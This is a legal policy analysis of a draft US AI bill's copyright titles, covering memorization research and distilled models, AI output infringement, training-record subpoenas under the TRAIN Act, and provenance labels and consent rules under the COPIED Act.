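In most civil cases, a party must show that its account is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, though lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), the Supreme Court described it as requiring a party to show that its claim is "highly probable".

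A developer that controls every step from training data to distilled model has the best chance of meeting exception A. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Suno says it built its September 2026 model, v6, from scratch using only licensed music from partners such as Warner, BMG and Believe. If Suno distilled v6 into a smaller model, it could show a court its licenses and training records. But because of the word "exclusively" in the exception, one unlicensed recording could disqualify the model.

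If a company distills someone else's model (the teacher), its liability depends on the meaning of "materials". If the materials are the teacher's outputs, permission from the teacher's developer might be enough, even if the teacher was trained on pirated books. If they include the teacher's own training data, the company would need records that it probably cannot get. The second reading fits the apparent purpose of the rule better, because the first would let developers benefit from pirated works by distilling a model that was trained on them and has a permissive license.

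Exception B requires the developer to prove a negative, and research suggests that few general-purpose models could qualify. A model has memorized a passage if its weights store that passage in some form. Researchers usually detect this through extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that the usual minimum length is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter match may be a coincidence.

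Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least one in a thousand. For comparison, a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 tokens about once in 200 tries.

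Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. No model yielded more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that the researchers generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages from the book's opening words.

Even the typical result would not satisfy exception B, because a single memorized passage from one copyrighted book would rule out the exception. The seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that people often quote online. A developer could leave the novel out of its training data and still produce a model that contains those lines.

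A model may contain a passage even if researchers fail to extract it. When the researchers used longer prompts of 800 tokens, the share of *Beloved* they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a more sensitive test, which compares a suspected training passage with similar text that the model cannot have seen. For some books, the test could detect memorized passages that the model had only about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of producing. No realistic amount of prompting would extract them, but they are arguably still "embedded" in the model. The paper also warns that the test can miss memorized passages. An output filter stops users from seeing memorized text but leaves it in the weights, so it would not solve the problem.

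Distillation can reduce memorization. Borkar and colleagues trained a large teacher model on a million web passages, then distilled it into a small student using the same passages. They also trained another small model on those passages in the ordinary way. The student memorized 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.17% for the ordinary small model. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary small model had not, the student memorized only 18. The student still memorized about 700 passages in total, and exception B allows none.

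The student in that experiment saw the passages directly, so the result is weak evidence of what a student learns from the teacher's output alone. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, studied students that never saw the original data. On the paper's main measure of extraction, these students memorized 57% more than models of the same size that had trained on that data. Borkar and colleagues found that students inherited 2.7 times as many of the teacher's memorized passages when they learned from its finished text instead of its full list of probabilities for each token. Finished text is often all an outside company can get from a commercial model.

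The burden of proof would matter most where the science is disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper argued that this measurement was invalid, partly because it counted matches of only five words. Cooper also reported that current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the paper. If a judge could not tell who was right, a plaintiff who relied on the figure would lose the point today, whereas under section 107(b)(3) the developer of a distilled model would lose it.

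### When AI output infringes

Section 107(b)(4) is a single sentence. If AI generates content that "reproduces or derives from copyrighted works", that generation is infringement.

Courts ask whether the output is substantially similar to protected expression in the owner's work. *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* (Whitford, 2026) reports that judges were still applying this test to AI output in May 2026. Authors and musicians can meet it fairly easily at the start of a case. In October 2025, Judge Stein let authors sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's summaries of George R.R. Martin's novels. He found that one summary conveyed "the overall tone and feel of the original work" through its plot, characters and themes (IPWatchdog, *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, 2025). The next month, another judge let news publishers sue the AI company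 Cohere over article summaries, while accepting that the facts in the articles were free to use (Loeb & Loeb, *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, 2025).

Country musician Tony Justice's case against Suno also survived a motion to dismiss, although he had not identified any output that copied his own songs. His complaint included about 100 examples of output resembling other people's songs. In August 2026, Judge Dennis Saylor found it plausible that Suno had also produced songs similar to Justice's, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. Justice will still need to show such output later. None of these rulings decided that an output infringed.

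The draft's phrase "derives from" could remove the similarity test. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that every output of a language model derives from its training data in some sense, so the rule would make almost every major model illegal. A court could avoid this broadest reading by giving "derives from" the same meaning as "derivative work", which the Copyright Act already defines. But section 1502 uses "derivative work", and courts usually assume that Congress chooses different words to mean different things. The objection is therefore serious, and Congress could resolve it by using "derivative work" in both places.

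Section 107(b)(4) also omits the word "unauthorized". Under a literal reading, a novelist who asked a chatbot to translate her own book would cause an infringement, and so would a user of a fully licensed music generator. Courts would probably infer an exception for authorized uses, since infringement normally means using a work without permission.

The draft's effect on parody is harder to predict. Section 107 provides that fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", but the sentence the draft would add there has no exception for fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use. If the draft had been law and the rappers had used AI to write the parody, the song's publisher could have argued that it derived from the song and therefore infringed. The rappers could have replied that section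 107(b)(2) expressly excludes training from fair use, so Congress would have excluded output too if it had meant to. The rappers' argument seems stronger, but relying on it would be risky for a comedian.

The draft does not specify who infringes when AI generates the content. Under current law, direct infringement requires a deliberate act of copying. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that when a cable customer recorded a program on the company's remote equipment, the customer made the copy. The AI search company Perplexity has used that decision to argue that its users, rather than the company, make any copies. Courts had not previously evaluated this argument for a generative search engine, according to Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*. The copyright scholar Pager would instead hold the AI system's provider directly liable for assembling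 the library and letting users copy from it, if the work was in the training data and the output is substantially similar.

In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues suggested considering how hard the user had to work to get the infringing text. The case against the developer is stronger if a simple prompt produces it than if someone had to run hundreds of prompts.

Owners can also sue a developer for contributing to its users' infringement, but the Supreme Court narrowed such claims against internet providers in 2026, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). Midjourney, an image generator, has since argued that it is not liable to Disney and Warner Bros. merely because some people use its service to infringe (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). Section 107(b)(4) would let owners argue that the user,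 the developer and the company running the service are all direct infringers, but it would give judges no guidance on choosing among them.

### Copyright in AI-made adaptations

Section 1502 would add a subsection to section 103 of the Copyright Act, which covers derivative works and compilations. An AI-made derivative work that the owner of the original had not authorized would count as infringing, and nobody could claim or register copyright in it.

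Much AI output already has no copyright. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Copyright Office refuses to register works made entirely by AI, and that the Supreme Court left that policy in place in March 2026 by declining to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its author. The Office does register human contributions to a work made with AI, such as human-written lyrics or a creative arrangement of generated images, but it generally considers prompts alone insufficient.

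Section 1502 would therefore make the most difference to works that people create partly with AI. Suppose a filmmaker writes and shoots a film, then uses AI to generate a short piece of music that turns out to be an unauthorized adaptation of a famous theme. Existing section 103 denies copyright only to the part of a work that uses the earlier material unlawfully, so the filmmaker would lose protection for the music but keep it for the rest of the film.

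The draft could prevent registration of the whole film. New section 103(c)(4) provides that nothing in the subsection permits registration of works that "incorporate infringing AI-generated derivative material". Blackburn probably meant this to ban registration. Read literally, though, it only limits how courts may interpret the new subsection, and the filmmaker would apply under other parts of the Act. If the Copyright Office did treat it as a ban, the filmmaker could still sue pirates after a refusal, but could not claim statutory damages or attorneys' fees. Pirates would also have a reason to search the film for an infringing AI-made element.

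Section 1502 has no exception for fair use either. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that an unauthorized stage parody of the film *Point Break* was fair use, so its author could own copyright in the new material. An author who used AI to produce a similar show might lose that protection. The draft does not specify how much of the work AI would have to produce.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm with five employees downloads an open-weight music model that was trained on unlicensed songs. The model's license allows distillation. The firm uses the model to generate 100,000 songs, then trains a smaller model on them. A user asks the smaller model for a song in the style of a well-known country hit.

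| Provision | What follows from the text | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fair use ban, section 107(b)(2) | The firm cannot claim fair use for any protected music it copied to build its model | Whether it copied any, since it trained on newly generated songs |
| Presumption, section 107(b)(3) | The presumption applies because the firm distilled its model | Whether a model that "incorporates" songs infringes for that reason alone |
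| Exception A | The firm must show that it used only authorized materials | Whether the open model's license is enough |
| Exception B | The firm must show that no protected expression from the original songs remains | Whether any existing test could show this |
| Output rule, section 107(b)(4) | A new song that repeats the hit's lyrics and melody infringes | Whether a song that copies only the style infringes, and who is liable |
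| Adaptation rule, section 1502 | An unauthorized AI-made adaptation of the hit gets no copyright | Whether the Copyright Office could register a film that includes it |

If the new song contained the hit's chorus, the hit's writer or publisher would have a good claim today. If it shared only the hit's style, such as its tempo, instruments and mood, they would normally have no claim. Under the draft, they could argue that the song derives from the hit because the user named the hit in the prompt. According to Houghton, Suno says its current models turn artists' names into general descriptions of musical characteristics. A developer that did the same with song titles could argue that the output came from the description rather than the hit.

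The record label has a separate copyright in the recording, which existing law protects less broadly. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, a new recording can closely imitate an old one without infringing it if it does not reuse the actual sounds. Suno (2025) relied on this rule in a motion to dismiss. Section 107(b)(4) has no exception for sound-alikes, but the draft leaves section 114(b) in place, so a judge would have to reconcile the two. Imitating the singer's voice would raise a separate question under Title XII.

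The firm's largest risk would come from the model itself, regardless of what users asked it to produce. If a court held that the presumption made the model infringing, a publisher with 10,000 timely registered songs in the original training data could claim at least $7.5 million in statutory damages under the ordinary minimum. The publisher would first have to find out which of its songs the open model was trained on.

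## Subpoenas for training records

Copyright owners usually cannot find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. Few AI companies publish their training data, and no federal law requires them to show it to creators, as Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025) notes. Prompting the model is an unreliable test because a model may never reproduce most of the works it was trained on. Title XIII, the TRAIN Act, would let an owner demand the relevant records before filing a lawsuit.

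Even owners who are already suing can miss important facts. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023. They say they learned only 21 months later, from Judge Alsup's ruling in a different case, *Bartz*, that the company had downloaded pirated books, including songbooks. They said one of the pirate libraries held more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Government's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). Judge Lee refused to let them add a claim about the downloads so late, so they filed a second suit in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Anthropic for $3bn over ‘brazen’ copyright infringement of 20,000+ songs*.

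### From Welch's bill to Title XIII

Peter Welch, a Democratic senator from Vermont, introduced the TRAIN Act alone on 21 November 2024. Earlier that month Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, had told him at a hearing that it was "absolutely" a concern that creators could not tell whether developers had used their work (Welch, *Welch Leads Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators*, 2024). The bill never came to a vote, according to PYMNTS, and lapsed when that Congress ended.

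Welch tried again on 24 July 2025 with S. 2455. Ripon Advance's *Blackburn's bipartisan bill targets illegal use of copyrighted material for AI training* reported that Blackburn was the lead cosponsor. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Adam Schiff also cosponsored the bill. Blackburn argued that Tennessee's musicians and artists needed a way to find out whether their work had been used to train AI and to seek payment if it had.

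Title XIII repeats the text of the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), which addressed some obvious objections to the 2024 version. The 2024 bill covered companies that merely deployed a model, and it had no confidentiality duty and no penalty for requests made in bad faith. The 2025 bill excluded those companies, added both safeguards, and stated expressly that owners could ask only about their own works.

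Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House version with the same wording on 22 January 2026. It went to committee that day (BillTrack50, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act*, 2026). In April, Welch and Blackburn discussed the bill with more than 20 artists on Capitol Hill (Senator Peter Welch, *Welch and Blackburn Host 20+ Music Artists on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Neither chamber has voted on it, and both versions will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

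Title XIII is easier than Title XV to reconcile with the White House's advice to leave fair use to the courts, because it would let copyright owners obtain evidence without changing the fair use test.

### How the subpoena would work

The legal or beneficial owner of a copyright, or anyone acting with the owner's authority, could request a subpoena. The usual example of a beneficial owner is a songwriter who signed her copyright over to a publisher in return for royalties. She could request a subpoena even if her publisher did not. Title XIII does not require registration, so a photographer could get the records before deciding whether registering and suing was worth the cost.

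The recipient of a subpoena must be a developer of a generative model. A developer makes, owns or substantially modifies the model, and also curates its training data or carries out or supervises its training. A company that only runs someone else's model is not covered. An organization that compiles datasets but has no model of its own also seems to be excluded, although the definition mentions "third party" curators. A startup that fine-tunes an open model would count as a developer, but would have to disclose only the works it used itself. To learn about the original training, a copyright owner would have to subpoena the original developer, which might be in China.

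The owner would file a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration with the clerk of any federal district court. In the declaration she would swear that:

- she has a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained the model on at least one of her works;
- she wants the records in order to find out whether it did; and
- she will use them only to protect her rights.

A subjective belief must be honest but need not be reasonable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, interpreted the good faith requirement for copyright takedown notices this way in 2004. The copyright owner would not have to offer evidence for her belief.

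If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to sign the subpoena without a judge first considering whether the owner's belief was plausible. The developer would then have to "expeditiously" disclose copies of the works, or records that identify them with certainty. Title XIII sets no deadline in days and does not make the owner pay for the search. The records would not have to show when the developer copied a work or where it got the copy, although both facts could matter in a later lawsuit.

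A judge could still become involved afterwards. Title XIII adopts the ordinary federal rules for subpoenas except where its own text differs. Under those rules, a recipient can object in writing or ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena that is unduly burdensome or would reveal trade secrets. A court can also hold a recipient in contempt for disobeying. Copyright owners might argue that the duty to disclose "expeditiously" overrides the right to object, but a court would probably uphold that right because Title XIII does not expressly remove it.

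The owner could not pass the records to anyone else "without proper authorization or consent". The text does not specify whose consent she needs, and it has no express exception for her lawyer or for evidence in court, though a judge would almost certainly allow both. But the duty would stop her from warning other writers. The music publishers learned of Anthropic's downloads from Alsup's public ruling, but a novelist who received similar records under Title XIII would have to keep them private unless she sued.

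A court could sanction an owner who requested a subpoena in bad faith. A careless but sincere request would probably go unpunished.

If a developer failed to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. The developer could rebut the presumption, but Title XIII does not specify how much proof that would take. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the developer would normally have to produce only some contrary evidence, and the plaintiff would still have to persuade the court. The presumption is therefore much weaker than Title XV's presumption for distilled models, which a developer could rebut only with clear and convincing evidence.

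### Records that no longer exist

Title XIII does not require developers to keep records. David Israelite, the head of the National Music Publishers' Association, credited the bill with "instituting precise record-keeping standards" in Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), but the bill's text contains no such standards.

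A company may delete training data before copyright owners sue. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books, which the company made into two datasets and used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI deleted the datasets in mid-2022, before anyone had sued it, according to Stein (2026) in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. It later recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors suing it, who say these versions are incomplete.

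It is unclear how Title XIII would have applied if OpenAI had recovered nothing. A truthful reply that no records exist might count as compliance, which would reward developers for deleting data early. If it counted as a failure to comply, even a developer that deleted its records for an innocent reason would have to rebut the presumption without them. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring developers to keep a list of their training data for a fixed number of years.

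### Existing subpoenas and lawsuits

Welch modeled the procedure on section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, which helps owners identify people who infringe copyright online. An owner must file a copy of a takedown notice, a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration, according to Boston University's *Subpoenas to Identify Infringers*. A clerk issues this subpoena too. But the takedown notice must identify particular infringing material and where to find it, while an owner using Title XIII would need only her belief.

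In a case about the film *Fall*, a judge reviewed the subpoena too late to protect most of the people affected. The film's owners used section 512(h) to subpoena the internet provider Cox for the names behind 29 internet addresses. One subscriber objected, saying he had left his Wi-Fi without a password. Cox disclosed the other 28 identities. A magistrate judge then found the subpoena invalid because section 512(h) does not cover companies that merely provide a connection. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *In re Subpoena of Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications* (Christen, 2025).

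*Court Orders Unmasking Subpoena of Alleged Infringers* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, called the procedure a "historical anachronism" that does little to protect the privacy of the accused. That criticism applies less to Title XIII, because Cox was handing over its customers' information, while an AI developer would be handing over its own and would have a strong reason to object in time.

Title XIII might also face a constitutional challenge. In 2003 Verizon argued that federal courts cannot issue subpoenas under section 512(h) when no lawsuit is pending. A trial judge rejected the argument, and the appeals court ruled for Verizon on other grounds without deciding the question. A developer could make the same argument against Title XIII.

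Owners who have already sued can get much more through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to give the music publishers the text and metadata of two pirated book collections, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). A year later, another magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the training images and videos for five generations of its models to storage controlled by the film studios' lawyers (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026)).

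Such access usually comes with strict conditions. The law firm Sterne Kessler described protocols that let a few approved people inspect the data on a standalone computer in a secure room. OpenAI introduced one of the first such protocols in 2024.

| | Section 512(h) | Title XIII | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner needs first | A takedown notice | A sworn belief | A lawsuit |
| Who controls access | A clerk | A clerk | The parties, with a judge settling disputes |
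| What the owner can get | An alleged infringer's identity | Copies or records of her own works | Whole datasets, internal documents and testimony |

Discovery is harder to get from companies that are not part of the lawsuit. In September 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic give evidence to authors and publishers suing Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). Title XIII would have let the plaintiffs ask both companies about the plaintiffs' works, but it would not have given them the evidence they wanted on file sharing, licensing and the market.

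### A songwriter with 40 songs

Suppose a songwriter owns 40 registered songs, and Titles XIII and XV are both in force. She sends a subpoena to a company that has just released a music generator. The company ignores it, and she sues. A court would presume that the company copied her songs, and Title XV would rule out fair use for new copying to train AI. She would still have to deal with the following points:

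1. **Ownership.** She must show that she owns valid copyrights. Her registration certificates would normally be enough unless the company had contrary evidence.
2. **Copying, if the company responds.** Suppose the company produces training logs that omit ten of her songs. She could no longer rely on the presumption for those ten and would need other evidence, probably from discovery.
3. **Purpose and date.** The presumption covers copying, but not why or when the company copied. A judge could easily infer that a music generator's developer copied songs for training. But if the copying took place before Title XV took effect, the company could probably still plead fair use.
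4. **Timely registration.** She can claim statutory damages only for the songs that she registered in time. For the rest she must prove her loss or the company's profits.
5. **Willfulness.** To get more than $30,000 per song, she must prove that the infringement was willful. The company's silence about a subpoena would not show what it knew when it copied the songs.

Her statutory damages would also depend on how the court counted the songs. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York counted songs issued together as an album as one work. Other courts have allowed separate awards for songs with independent economic value.

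| Songs that qualify | Ordinary minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if willful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40, counted separately | $30,000 | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| 30 registered in time, counted separately | $22,500 | $900,000 | $4.5 million |
| All 40, counted as four albums | $3,000 | $120,000 | $600,000 |

At the lower end, few lawyers would take the case unless the court could separately award attorneys' fees. The presumption also gives a company that did copy the songs little reason to answer the subpoena, since its records would be stronger proof of the copying. The threat of contempt would give it more reason to answer.

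### Objections and replies

One objection is that almost anyone could get a subpoena. Chen, writing for a Berkeley law journal, called the lower threshold the bill's central feature. Developers collect so much of the public web that most people who have published anything there could honestly believe a large model was trained on it, so the oath would exclude very few requests. The Recording Industry Association of America has called the bill narrow, which fairly describes the records an owner could get, but a large number of people could request them.

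Court clerks could receive many requests. ASCAP alone has more than a million members. If one in a hundred sought a subpoena to each of five developers, clerks would have to issue 50,000. Owners could also ask again whenever a developer released a new model. Title XIII lets authorized representatives act for owners, so organizations could reduce the burden by combining requests, but the title does not require them to.

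Training data can also be hard to search. Sterne Kessler noted that it can be too large to hand over in a reviewable form and may require different tools for different formats and languages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation raised a related objection to AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to list the registered works they use. In a post republished in Techdirt's *ai training*, it argued that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works for developers to check.

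The California objection is weaker against Title XIII, because the owner would come forward and the developer would only have to search for her works. A known song lyric is fairly easy to find in a text dataset, but a cropped photograph or an unlabeled recording is harder to find, and Title XIII does not expressly require the owner to supply a copy for comparison. Requiring one would make searches cheaper and more accurate. The cost would still burden small developers most, since the title does not exempt them.

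Developers also treat their selection of training data as a trade secret. Supporters can reply that each owner would see only records of her own works and could not share them. That is a good answer for a single songwriter, but a publisher with a million songs could learn much more, including which parts of its catalog a developer preferred, and could use that knowledge in licensing talks. A judge could limit what the publisher saw, but only if the developer objected.

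Subpoenas might also prevent some lawsuits. In a press release from Representative Madeleine Dean, Tracey Armstrong, head of the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses published works, said the bill would let owners get information without suing. An owner who learned that a developer had not used her work would have no reason to sue the developer over training. If the developer had used it, she might ask for a license fee before suing, although Title XV would make a lawsuit more attractive if the developer refused.

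### The European training summary

The European Union already requires disclosure without individual requests. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the main public datasets and describe licensed and other data in general terms. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected material from, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies.

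The summary does not list individual works, partly to protect trade secrets. A songwriter might learn that a developer collected text from a website that carries her lyrics, but not whether the developer used them. Title XIII would give her that answer, but only if she knew which developer to ask. The two rules would work well together, because a public summary would help owners direct their subpoenas to the right companies.

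In February 2026, Schiff and John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, introduced a separate proposal for more transparency, the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026) welcomed the proposal, but Blackburn's draft does not include it.

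## Provenance labels and consent to use labeled works

A copyright owner could use a subpoena under Title XIII to learn what a developer had already done with her work. Title XIV, the COPIED Act, would let her set terms for its use in advance, but only if the work had a provenance label. In recent tests, social media platforms stripped most such labels from uploaded files.

### From the COPIED Act to Title XIV

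Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act on 11 July 2024. Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, cosponsored it. The law firm Mintz (2024) thought it unlikely to pass in that Congress, and it did not. The same three senators reintroduced it on 9 April 2025 as S. 1396. Legisletter's bill tracker page, *S. 1396*, lists no action since the bill went to the Commerce Committee that day.

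Supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Industry Association of America, broadcasters and newspaper groups, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*. The Nashville Songwriters Association International supported the bill because songwriters can better afford to bring a case in a local civil court. Title XIV would let owners sue in any "court of competent jurisdiction", which would probably include state courts, whereas copyright suits have to go to federal court.

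### How a label works

The leading technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a concert with a camera that supports it:

1. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as the time and the device. C2PA calls these assertions.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the protected parts of the file.
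3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a secret key. The signed package is called a manifest, and a certificate identifies who signed it.
4. If the photographer crops the picture in editing software that supports the standard, the software records the crop in a new manifest.
5. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. A mismatch means that someone changed the picture or the manifest after signing.

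A valid manifest proves only that the signer made the statements in it about a picture, not that the picture is truthful. The manifest is usually stored in the same file as the picture, so a screenshot does not copy it.

Software embeds a watermark in a picture or sound by slightly changing pixels or audio samples in a pattern that a matching decoder can detect. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that it can survive and reconnect a file stripped of its manifest to a fuller record stored elsewhere. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) recommended combining the two for this reason, but warned that no method is foolproof.

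Both methods work less well for text. Young and colleagues noted that C2PA manifests suit only structured documents such as PDFs, and that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks. Lyrics and news articles on ordinary web pages are therefore harder to label than photographs, although the bill's sponsors promised journalists and songwriters control.

### Duties on toolmakers and platforms

Under Title XIV, the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set up a public-private partnership to develop voluntary standards for labels, watermarks and the detection of AI-made content. The title would not make C2PA's standard compulsory. NIST would also research how well labels, watermarks and detection tools resist tampering, and run a public education campaign. The text sets no deadline for the voluntary standards, so the toolmakers' duty could begin before the standards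 are ready.

The labeling duty would start two years after enactment and apply to makers of two kinds of commercial tools. Makers of AI generators would have to let users label output as synthetic. Makers of tools used primarily to create or substantially modify creative works, such as photo editors and music software, would have to let users attach information about a work's origin. If a user added a label, the toolmaker would have to take reasonable measures to make it hard to remove. The draft does not exempt small toolmakers.

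The label is a weak defense against deepfakes because users choose whether to add it, and someone making a deceptive video can leave it off. The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of AI generators to mark their output. That requirement took effect in August 2026, with a four-month grace period for existing systems.

Title XIV has two bans on removing labels. The general ban covers anyone who knowingly removes or alters one to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. A stricter ban applies to covered platforms, which are websites and apps available in the United States, including search engines, with at least one of the following:

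- $50 million in annual revenue; or
- 25 million monthly active users in at least three of the 12 months before the violation.

A covered platform could break the law without knowing it or deceiving anyone. The only exception is for security research. Platforms routinely shrink and compress uploads, which can delete a manifest or make its hash no longer match the file. They would have to preserve the original provenance information and perhaps sign a new manifest for the compressed copy.

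Section 1202 of the Copyright Act already bans removing details such as the author's name or the terms of use, with statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so the sponsors overstated their case when they claimed that no existing law prohibits removing provenance information. But under Section 1202 the owner must show that whoever removed the details knew, or had reason to know, that doing so would enable or conceal infringement, which the platform ban does not require.

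### The consent rule

Section 1405(c) would make it unlawful to knowingly use labeled content for a commercial purpose, either to train "a system that uses artificial intelligence or an algorithm" or to generate synthetic or synthetically modified content, without the owner's "express, informed consent". The user would also have to follow the owner's terms, including any on payment.

The label would not have to mention AI. C2PA (2026) stated that it has no standard assertion on data mining and that rights management is outside the scope of its standard. A separate add-on, CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion*, lets owners mark generative training as allowed, not allowed or constrained. Under section 1405(c), a label recording only a camera and a date would have the same effect as "not allowed". This would give C2PA labels a legal function that the coalition did not design them for.

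Consent would also have to be explicit, so a developer could not rely on implied permission to use labeled works, though it might be able to under Title XV.

The second half of the rule covers uses that Title XV's ban on fair use probably does not cover. An advertising agency would need the photographer's consent to put a labeled photograph into an image generator, and an AI search company might need consent to write summaries from labeled articles. Section 1405(c) has no exception for fair use, so a professional comedian who used AI to alter a labeled photograph for a parody could break the rule even if the parody was fair use under copyright law.

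| | Consent rule (section 1405(c)) | Fair use ban (section 1501) |
|---|---|---|
| What it depends on | A provenance label | Copyright infringement |
| Noncommercial training | Not covered | Covered |
| Registration before suing | Not required | Required for American works |
| Who can enforce it | FTC, states and owners | Copyright owners |
| Statutory damages | No | Yes, for works registered in time |

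When the senators first introduced the bill, the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) asked whether it would supplant the Copyright Act. Title XIV would leave that Act in place but add a second right for labeled works that does not depend on infringement. Section 1407 protects the existing rights of copyright owners but not users' rights, such as fair use. The consent rule would therefore matter most if Congress dropped Title XV and the courts found that training is fair use. In that case, owners of labeled works could still refuse to allow their use in training.

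The rule might cover works that are no longer in copyright. It protects a digital representation of any work of authorship "described in" section 102 of the Copyright Act, and does not expressly require a current copyright. A museum could label its scan of a nineteenth-century painting and claim to own the scan. A developer would reply that the rule also refers to terms required by "the owner of copyright", so the work must have a copyright owner. The developer's reading is more sensible, but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the rule to copyrighted works.

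### What a developer would have to know

The word "knowingly" could become the largest gap in the rule. A developer knows that it is collecting images, but its crawler may discard the metadata without reading it. If the rule requires knowledge of the label, the developer could argue that it did not know the label existed. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, so relying on this defense would be risky, but it might work for a company that had never built software to check for labels.

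The standard is stricter for stripped labels. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that someone had removed the label unlawfully. Oddly, a careless developer could have a better defense for using a photograph with its label intact than for using one whose label a platform had removed.

The stricter standard applies only if the removal broke the law. A fan who takes a screenshot of a labeled photograph and posts it on a small forum has probably not broken either ban. A company could then train on the screenshot unless the label was still "associated with" it, perhaps through a watermark.

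Title XIV bans removing or altering a provenance label but does not expressly ban attaching a false one to someone else's work. A developer that got permission from the person named in a false label would still have used the work without the real owner's consent, although it could argue that it did not do so knowingly.

### Enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce all of Title XIV's duties as it enforces its own rules on unfair and deceptive practices, for which it can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per knowing violation. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of residents, but not while the FTC had a case pending against the same defendant over the same violation.

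Owners of labeled works could sue over unlawful removal of the labels or use of the works without consent, within four years of when they discovered or should have discovered the violation. They could not sue a toolmaker for failing to offer labels. Blackburn's official summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, lists enforcement by the FTC and the states but omits the private suits and the consent rule. The Commerce Committee had promoted both when the senators reintroduced the bill.

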